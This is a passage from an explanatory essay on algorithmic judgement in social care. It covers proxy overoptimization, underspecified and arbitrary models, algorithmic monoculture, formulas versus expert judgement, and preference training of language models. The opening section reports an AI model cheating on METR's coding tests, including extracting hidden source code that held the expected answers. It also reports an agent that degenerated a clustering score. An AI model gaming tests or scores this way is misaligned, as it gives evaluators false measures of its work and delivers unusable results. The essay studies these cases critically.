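Recent AI agents show directly what happens when software pursues a written score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) said the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, but warned that later ones might be. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according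 to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol often improved its results by exploiting bugs or using methods the task ruled out, which METR calls cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

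A stricter score does not always solve the problem. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that sorted items into nested groups and scored higher when the items in each group were more alike. It made more and smaller groups until the lowest levels held single items, which made the result unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs with more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once. The developers concluded that the criteria conflicted.

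A machine can do all of this without intending harm. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that an agent can exploit an omission without deception, and that agents can try out possibilities far faster than people can. METR could recognise cheating because its tasks came with rules and a correct solution, but a council that let an agent plan Mrs Pryce's care would have no such solution to compare the plan with.

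### Tools that give a score once

A model that scores each applicant once and that nobody retrains exerts much less optimization pressure than a system that searches thousands of care plans for the highest score. Choosing the highest scores still selects for errors, but the worst results the theory predicts come from a long or powerful search. Even without a search, the model can do harm if its proxy was poor from the start, as when hospital software predicted costs instead of illness.

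However, the people around the tool can do the searching. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with a law named after the social scientist Donald Campbell: the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. Suppose applicants learn that two falls in a year will move them into a higher band. Some will mention falls they would otherwise have hidden out of embarrassment, which will improve the council's information. Others will start to count a stumble as a fall, and agencies that earn more from clients in the higher band may encourage them. If the council later retrains its model on these answers, reported falls will predict need less well, and the model will probably give them less weight, even for people who really fell.

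Mrs Pryce will keep telling officials that she manages perfectly well. If the budget is fixed, every applicant who learns to score higher leaves less for her.

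## Why equally accurate models judge the same person differently

Even if the council chooses a target variable it is happy with, it may be able to train many equally accurate models that give Mrs Pryce different hours.

### Many models with the same score

A model's risk is the average penalty for its errors:

$$R(f) = E[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $X$ stands for the recorded facts, $Y$ for the outcome, $f(X)$ for the prediction, and $\ell$ for the penalty when the two differ. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every model that a training pipeline could return. The models that are nearly as good as the best one form a smaller set,

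$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if this set has many members. Developers estimate risk from held-out cases, so their test cannot separate the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$. This matters if those models behave differently on cases unlike the ones in the test.

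D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each patient infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with a $D$ of 5 gives a rate of 0.3, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10, so nobody can distinguish the two from early case counts. They found settings that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

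### Changing only the random seed

A large neural network could become too many different good models to list. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same network several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They checked that the resulting models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. Then they stress-tested the models on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice.

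One study trained 50 copies of a common image classifier. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies typically gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images.

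The medical results were similar. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions differed in accuracy on one of the darker skin types more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers call that result exploratory.

Their most detailed case used the hospital records of 703,782 American veterans to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals do routine blood tests in the morning and test worrying patients at other times, so a model can learn to use the timing of a test as a clue. The researchers trained 15 models, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. They then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests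 with no direct bearing on kidney injury. The scores fell and varied more between models. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one was affected far more than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one model were at different points in the patients' records from those that flipped in the other.

This differs from the better-known problem of a mismatch between training data and real use. Doctors often draw in ink around a mole they suspect is cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs will learn to use the ink as a clue. Every accurate copy of the model will do so, because the ink helps predict the diagnosis in those data, and every copy will get worse when the ink is missing. With an underspecified pipeline, copies that pass the same test differ in how much they rely on a misleading clue. A council could find out which problem it had by retraining its model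 a few times and checking whether the same mistakes came back.

### Disagreement about individuals

Two models can also be equally accurate because they are wrong about different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. If a prediction is a yes or a no, two models can disagree about someone only when one of them is wrong, so

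$$\Pr(f_1 \ne f_2) \le R(f_1) + R(f_2)$$

where the risk is now simply the share of people a model gets wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 10 per cent of people can therefore disagree about up to 20 per cent, and they reach that limit if they never make the same mistake.

In an example from the paper, there are 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The outcome happens only to people for whom exactly one of the facts is true. A points-based score with a single cut-off can judge at most 75 people correctly. There are four ways to reach 75, each wrong about a different 25 people. Any two of these models disagree about half the group, and each person's result depends on which model is chosen.

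Marx and colleagues then analysed real data on 5,380 people whom American courts had assessed with COMPAS. They built their own models to predict rearrest from facts such as age, sex and previous offences, and the best was wrong about a third of the time. Another model, with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, gave different predictions for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best one. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people with at least one such disagreement ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

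These figures are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most. When they fitted 1,100 models by ordinary methods, the figures fell from 17 and 44 per cent to 7 and 10 per cent. The larger figures still matter to anyone who has to justify a decision, because if an equally accurate model would have released a defendant, the reasons a court draws from its own model are a better explanation of the model than of the defendant.

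The choice of model can also affect some groups more than others. When Marx and colleagues predicted violent crime, it affected 72.9 per cent of African Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied predicted probabilities of rearrest, found a different pattern, with 39 per cent of African Americans, 49 per cent of white people and 98 per cent of Hispanic people affected. A council therefore could not assume it knew which of its applicants were most likely to be affected.

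### Measuring how arbitrary a prediction is

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how predictions change when the training data vary slightly, as they would if the council had started keeping records a month later. They trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on whether another would.

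Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models picked at random agree about someone. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict "no" and $B_1$ predict "yes", it is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 100 models, a 90–10 split gives a score of 0.82 and an even split gives just under 0.5. With a method that combines many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so chance effectively decided their predictions. In a census dataset on income, most people scored above 0.9. But a high score does not mean the prediction is right. A hundred models that lack any record of Mrs Pryce's neighbour could all make the same mistake about her.

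Cooper and colleagues also found that models from the same training procedure could differ greatly in how their errors were distributed across groups. In nearly all their datasets, most of the apparent unfairness disappeared when they averaged over many models. Someone who audits a single model may therefore be measuring differences that arose by chance in one training run.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same effect in medicine, where small changes in training altered the predictions for individual patients while overall performance stayed statistically indistinguishable. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes a related problem that companies call "churn", in which predictions change without becoming more accurate. A routine software update could change Mrs Pryce's hours in this way even though nothing in her life had changed.

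Whether she would notice depends partly on how the assessor uses the software's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that tested this by randomly assigning each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. Any difference in the reviewers' decisions would then come from the arbitrary choice of model.

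### One system for everyone

Once the council has picked a model, it uses that model for every applicant. In Boston University's *Computers are Poor Decision-Makers for Ill-Defined Problems* (2018), Sarah Scheffler, then a doctoral student in computer science, called the resulting uniform failure the biggest drawback of automation. When ten people bring food to a shared dinner, some bring too much and some too little, and the errors roughly cancel. Software that orders the food for every dinner will err in the same direction each time, so a person whose allergy it ignores will go hungry at every dinner.

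She thought the drawback was greatest where people disagree about the right answer, because a group will give a range of answers, and one may turn out to be better than the accepted one. But she pointed out that software may be a good replacement for a single human decision-maker, who offered no variety anyway.

Suppose 10,000 people who all deserve help each apply to five organisations, and each organisation wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them. The table compares five independent judges with five copies of one system.

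| | Five independent judges | Five copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused at least once | 6,723 | 2,000 |
| People refused by all five | 3 | 2,000 |

If five independent judges each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a person, the chance that all five refuse that person is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03 per cent. If the five are copies of one judge, it is 20 per cent. The number of mistakes is the same, but with copies they fall on fewer people.

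Human judges are never fully independent, since they share training, guidance and prejudices. If all five followed the same guidance in half of the cases and decided independently in the rest, about 10 per cent of people would still be refused by all five. Variety also helps only people who can try more than once. A jobseeker needs one offer out of five, but Mrs Pryce can't apply to other councils. Independence would matter to her if she asked for a review, because a second assessor might disagree with the first, whereas the same software would give the same answer for the same entries.

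### When arbitrariness becomes a wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person who loses by it. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't. They imagine a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly and probably bad for the firm, but in their view jobseekers have no general right to a sensible hiring rule. If the manager breaks a promise to use certain criteria, or discriminates by race, the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

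They think this changes when one system, or several built on the same data, makes decisions across a whole sector. Someone it misjudges then loses a wide range of opportunities, and a harm that large needs a justification. An accurate system has at least a weak justification, because it serves the employers' aims, but an arbitrary system has none. An arbitrary system could pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups and still turn away the same unlucky individuals every time.

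Creel and Hellman mainly discuss employers and lenders, who owe applicants relatively little. They accept that other rights can make even a single arbitrary decision wrong, and give criminal justice as an example. Home care in England seems to be another exception, because eligible adults have a legal claim to support from their council. If the council refuses Mrs Pryce care because of a random seed, she has grounds for complaint even if no other council uses the software.

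### Evidence from hiring

When many organisations rely on the same or similar software, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can hurt the organisations too. Employers who all use one algorithm can hire worse staff overall than if each had used its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single employer.

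Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using data from pymetrics, a company that screened about 3.4 million people for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. The company reused the results for any further application within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect several applications.

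Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation from the software, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers then ran applicants through the models for jobs they had not applied for, and found that every applicant would have got at least one recommendation. But applicants would have to make 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

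Some of this agreement could be justified, since a person may be a poor match for many similar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, whose rejections looked independent of one another. But those applications were part of an experiment, so employers may have had fewer real differences between applicants to agree about.

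Using separate models does not guarantee independent decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites 2022 work, also led by Bommasani, showing that models with shared components can produce similar outcomes for the same people. It also cites two 2025 studies of language models. In one, every model tested rejected some of the same job applicants. The other traced much of the similarity between models' outputs to the stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers. An employer who switches from one company's language model to another's may therefore gain less variety than expected.

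*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm follows. If each firm hires the best remaining candidate, firms will hire different people even if they use the same ranking, because anyone already hired has left the pool. The paper argues that there is no reason, without evidence, to expect a mixture of algorithms to reduce unemployment much. This is a good objection where the number of places is fixed, as at the day centre. It is weaker where the software compares each person with a cut-off, as pymetrics did and as an eligibility test does, because rejecting one applicant does not make room for another.

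### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

The council could train many models and take a majority vote. This usually improves accuracy and makes most results more stable, but for someone on whom 101 models split 51 to 50, the vote is hardly better than a coin toss. D'Amour and colleagues add that some models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ may rely on misleading clues, so averaging all of them can be worse than carefully choosing one that passes the relevant stress tests. Stricter selection doesn't have to reduce accuracy. When they removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, it predicted just as well on ordinary data. But more than one model may still meet the extra criteria. Marx and colleagues tried to settle on one model for the COMPAS data by choosing the one whose accuracy differed least by race, and still had 102 to choose from.

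Cooper and colleagues let their ensemble abstain when self-consistency fell below 0.75. On the census data, a typical single model was wrong about 17 per cent of people. The ensemble was wrong about 8 per cent of those it classified, and would have been wrong about close to 40 per cent of the rest. Somebody else must decide the cases it leaves, which at the same threshold could be almost half of those in the COMPAS data.

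Marx and colleagues suggest giving people the favourable result when good models disagree about them. A council that did this would give some applicants more hours and spend more overall.

Creel and Hellman propose building some randomness into the algorithms, to break up the uniformity rather than try to remove the arbitrariness. Take an applicant whom half of the equally accurate models would reject. If ten employers share one of these models, she has a 50 per cent chance of being rejected by all ten, but if each employer picks its own model at random, the chance falls to $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. The randomness doesn't help applicants whom every model would reject.

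Drawing a model at random for each person also has a drawback. If two neighbours have the same needs and the council gives one of them six hours and the other ten because it drew different models for them, the first has good reason to feel cheated, just as she would if the difference came from two assessors. A council that uses a single model treats people with identical records identically, and it can publish the model. That consistency is worth less when the council could equally well have used many other models, because it is then applying the same rule to everyone without a reason to prefer that rule to the others.

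The weight of the objection depends on what the council is handing out. Creel and Hellman note that people often see lotteries as a model of fairness. Drawing lots for the last place at the day centre would be easy to defend if the applicants' claims were close. A lottery over whether Mrs Pryce gets help with washing would be much harder to defend, because under the law that depends on whether she can wash herself. If the council's models disagree about whether she can, somebody should visit her to find out.

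## How human judgement compares with a formula

Sending someone to see Mrs Pryce helps only if the visitor judges well. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for almost a century, and the experts have rarely done better than the formulas on questions whose answers can be checked.

### From parole to psychiatry

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting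 success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person thinks over the facts, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines them. Meehl counted one study in the experts' favor, but that result was based on a statistical mistake. In all the other studies, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

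Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The eight studies had no obvious common feature that a council could use to decide when to trust its staff.

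In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had information they lacked. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form about their hobbies, families and places to work. A formula using only school grades and an aptitude test did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview, which gives some reason to doubt that a home visit would improve a forecast of falls.

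Many professionals object that statistics about groups are irrelevant to a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. He will play only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. They admit that choosing which group to compare a person with remains a real difficulty. Mrs Pryce is both a woman of 82 and someone who has fallen twice, and the rate of falls will differ depending on which group the council puts her in.

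### Equal weights and random weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded a set of features, and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

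Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tested how much a formula's accuracy depends on the exact weights given to its inputs. They put the inputs on a common scale, made each one count in the right direction, and otherwise chose the weights at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The fitted weights come from a standard regression and were tested on cases not used to fit them.

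| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

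Even formulas with random weights did better than the average judge. The 0.19 figure is uncertain because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale and Dawes could use only 23 of 111 students. Equal weights sometimes beat fitted ones because a regression on a small sample also fits the chance variation in that sample. Dawes put the minimum for regression at 15 or 20 cases per input.

The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums tend to rank people in much the same order. If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated and on the same scale, the correlation between $x + 2y$ and $2x + y$ is still 0.8. But Dawes thought this held only when the inputs do not conflict. They did conflict in the day-centre example, where X was in the most danger but was the least lonely, and changing the weights changed who got the place.

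His formulas also need each input to count in the same direction in every case. "Close relative nearby" does not, because an ill daughter may add to Mrs Pryce's needs. An assessor could fix this by recording "help available from relatives" instead. More elaborate formulas, in which one fact changes the effect of another, should in principle handle such cases better, but in Grove and Meehl's review their advantage was only about two percentage points once one unusually large study was set aside. This is some evidence that the reversals Jonathan Dancy described are less common in practice than in philosophy, at least in the tasks psychologists have studied.

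A formula can also include people's impressions. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 inputs, including psychiatrists' opinions of the patients' character. It correctly predicted remission for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so for 52 per cent. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to rely on a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate, though they add that finding the formula takes expertise.

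### Broken legs

Meehl gave an example of when to ignore a formula. The formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. The broken leg justifies ignoring the formula because it is rare, easy to verify and nearly decisive. An assessor's feeling that Mrs Pryce is a fighter who won't fall again doesn't justify it, because such feelings are common, hard to verify and far from decisive.

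An expert can be good at spotting a formula's mistakes and still make the predictions less accurate by overruling it. Suppose a formula that predicts falls is right for 80 of 100 applicants, and an assessor overrules it in 10 cases. If she picked those cases at random, the formula would have been wrong in about 2 of them. She finds 3 of its mistakes, but she also reverses 7 correct predictions, so the number of correct predictions drops from 80 to 76. To keep it at 80, she would have to choose cases in which the formula is wrong half the time.

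Experts rarely find out that they are doing this. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that some customers will tip badly, neglects them, and gets the bad tips he expected. People also remember a striking case that a formula got wrong more easily than the many cases it got right. Exceptions can also harm other people. If an admissions committee takes a candidate with a low score for a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for.

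Broken legs, the rare facts that make a formula's prediction wrong, do occur, and Mrs Pryce's neighbour moving away may be one. But if experts could reliably recognise them, they should have used their extra information to beat the formula in more than 8 of the 136 studies.

### Noise

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters independently priced the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent of their average price. The median difference was 55 per cent for underwriters and 43 per cent for the staff who valued claims. In home care, a 55 per cent difference would mean one assessor giving Mrs Pryce five hours a week and another giving her nearly nine.

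If $n$ judges give answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a question whose true answer is $t$, and $\bar{x}$ is their average answer, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{x} - t)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{noise squared}}$$

The true answer appears only in the first term. A council could therefore measure the noise among its assessors by giving twenty of them the same file, even though nobody knows the right number of hours. So noise is the part of the case against experts that applies best to poorly specified problems.

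The equation only partly applies here. If no correct number of hours exists, the left-hand side has no meaning, and the last term measures disagreement, not error. Two assessors may differ because one was tired, or because one puts more weight on privacy. Mrs Pryce can still complain that her care depends on who was on duty. A formula would remove that complaint by applying one view of privacy to everybody, without showing that it was the better one.

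### Bail decisions in New York

The most thorough modern comparison concerns bail. American police make over 10 million arrests a year, and soon after each one a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 such decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges' task was unusually well specified, because New York law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

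The researchers trained a model of many decision trees on each defendant's current charge, record and age, but not race or sex. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing as many people as the judges did, but choosing them by predicted risk, reduced failures to appear by 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

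These simulations face a difficulty that the researchers call selective labels: nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. If $Y$ is failure to appear and $X$ the recorded facts, the data give

$$E[Y \mid X, \text{released}]$$

but a policy that releases more people also needs

$$E[Y \mid X, \text{jailed}]$$

Jailed and released defendants with identical records may differ in risk. Suppose judges notice which defendants have family in the courtroom and jail the ones without family there. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than the released ones, and a model trained on released defendants would underestimate their risk.

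To get round this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on some judges being much more lenient than others, even though cases are assigned largely by chance. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. The model then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. All of these people had actually been released, so their outcomes are known. The model's choices would have prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' extra jailings did, because those judges jailed people from all levels of predicted risk. The test supports the claim that judges rank defendants badly, but it cannot directly confirm the larger gains from releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, because those gains depend on estimates.

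In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of how employers screen CVs, Cowgill (2020) argues that software can learn from inconsistent human decisions because they act as accidental experiments. If everyone made the same biased decision every time, the training data would never show how the people they turned away would have performed, and the software would copy the bias.

The study's other difficulty is that judges may have aims besides court attendance, which the researchers call omitted payoffs. These aims may lead a judge to jail fewer people than the model would in one group, or more in another. A comparison that scores only attendance would count those decisions as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore insist on specifying what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. They found that their simulated policy also reduced rearrests, including for violent crime,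 and that it kept nearly all its advantage when they barred it from increasing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. But court records would not show some aims, such as letting a defendant keep looking after her mother.

In 2024, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether any plausible set of aims could make New York judges' choices consistent with accurate predictions. He allowed the aims to depend on some facts about a defendant but not on others. On that assumption, he estimated that at least a fifth of the judges he studied made systematic mistakes about risk.

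Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and releasing people according to the model gave better results than the judges' own decisions. Dawes had reported the same effect in the 1970s, when formulas fitted to experts' predictions outperformed the experts. Such a formula applies a person's usual policy without the day-to-day variation. In New York, the judges lost more through inconsistency, on average, than they gained from seeing the defendant.

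### The judges who beat the algorithm

Even if judges do worse than a formula on average, some may do better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studies bail judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. It also allows for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

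The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. This is good evidence that some people can recognise a broken leg, meaning a fact outside the formula that should override it. But the researchers could identify these judges only because courts record whether each defendant turned up. A council trying to find the best tenth of its assessors would have no such record.

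Newer research has weakened one reason for preferring machines, but it has done little to strengthen the case for human judgement. Cantrell and colleagues found in 2026 that elaborate models predicted hundreds of teenage outcomes barely better than a single variable did. Much of the formulas' advantage in the older studies likewise came from applying any sensible rule consistently, which staff with a checklist could also do.

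### When nobody can score the answer

Each of these comparisons needed an outcome against which to score both the people and the formulas. Grove and Meehl left out studies whose results they could not convert into a hit rate, a correlation or something similar. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, limited his claim to predicting "codable criterion variables from codable predictor variables". The comparisons therefore show that formulas do well after somebody has specified the problem, as the law had done for New York's judges, but they can't show how well formulas do on problems that nobody has specified.

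In some studies, the outcome being predicted was an opinion. The Oregon formula predicted lecturers' ratings of their students, and another formula predicted which patients staff would judge, at a meeting, to have improved after electroshock. In both cases the formula was better than experts at predicting what other experts would later think. Dawes defended the ratings because lecturers' impressions largely determine a graduate's first job, but this would not persuade someone who thought lecturers undervalue original students.

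Measuring people can also change the outcome. Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. One woman decided to get divorced after counting, and Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts.

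Dawes wanted universities to choose students who would achieve what he called professional self-actualization, which nobody could define precisely or measure. He went beyond the evidence and suggested adding up test scores, grades and references anyway, because all three were probably related to it. This is a reasonable bet if people agree on which items to include and whether each should raise or lower the total. They may not agree on this for Mrs Pryce, because a high score for independence could be a reason to give her less help or a reason to protect the independence she has.

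One of his examples comes close to a decision like hers. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the psychologists used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and also less likely to injure people, and everyone accepted it. The exercise shows the value of separating aims from facts. But because the new bullet was better on both counts, it would have beaten the old one under any weights. Its success therefore does not show that equal weights are right when aims conflict.

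Dawes complained that critics kept appealing to better judges or more important outcomes without producing a study in which people did better than a formula. He called this arguing from a vacuum, and he was right about predictions. But no critic could produce such a study for a poorly specified problem, because there would be nothing to score the judgements against. The lack of such studies is therefore not evidence that formulas do better on these problems.

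Nobody has shown that human judgement is accurate where accuracy can't be checked, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it only where events follow regular patterns and the expert has had a good chance to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. A care assessor gets very little feedback. If Mrs Pryce gets ten hours a week and does not fall, the assessor cannot tell whether the ten hours prevented a fall or whether six would have been enough. Nor can the assessor learn from later events whether the extra visits were worth Mrs Pryce's loss of privacy.

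## Whether language models can judge without a written objective

A language model seems to avoid many of the difficulties described so far. The council could give it the assessor's notes instead of a form. If the assessor wrote about the neighbour who listens for Mrs Pryce's footsteps, the model can use that fact even though no designer provided a box for it. Nobody has to decide in advance whether a daughter nearby means less need, because the assessor can note whether she gives help or needs it. The model could also generate a follow-up question when Mrs Pryce mentions her sister.

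The people who train a language model show it good answers or say which of two answers they prefer, so nobody has to write down weights for safety and privacy. Marvin Minsky's comparator similarly picked the better of two attempts without defining a perfect one. Social workers who could never state the right number of hours might still supply thousands of such comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

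Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then usually train it to imitate answers that people have written. In the next stage, preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

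$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.41 in A's favour. The developers then adjust the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

The system therefore has an objective, though nobody wrote it as a formula for good care. It gives every answer a single score, and training pushes the model towards answers with higher scores. The score is a proxy for the raters' approval and, as with any proxy, optimizing it too much can make it a poor guide to that approval.

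The score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 whether 60 raters firmly put safety first and 40 firmly put privacy first, or all 100 found the choice hard and leaned slightly towards A.

Training can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for changing. The best policy under this objective gives the two answers in the ratio

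$$\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 1, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, as the raters did. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time, so it rarely gives the answer that the other 40 raters chose.

Even the order of the scores can depend on which other answers the raters see. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three visits a day first, two visits plus an alarm second, and an alarm alone third. The other 45 care more about privacy and rank two visits plus an alarm first, the alarm alone second, and three visits third. If the raters compare only the first two plans, three visits wins by 55 to 45. If they compare every pair, three visits wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, but two visits plus an alarm wins 145 of its 200 and gets the highest score. The compromise may well be the better plan, but it scored highest because somebody included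 a third plan that no rater put first, and no official had decided that this should affect the result.

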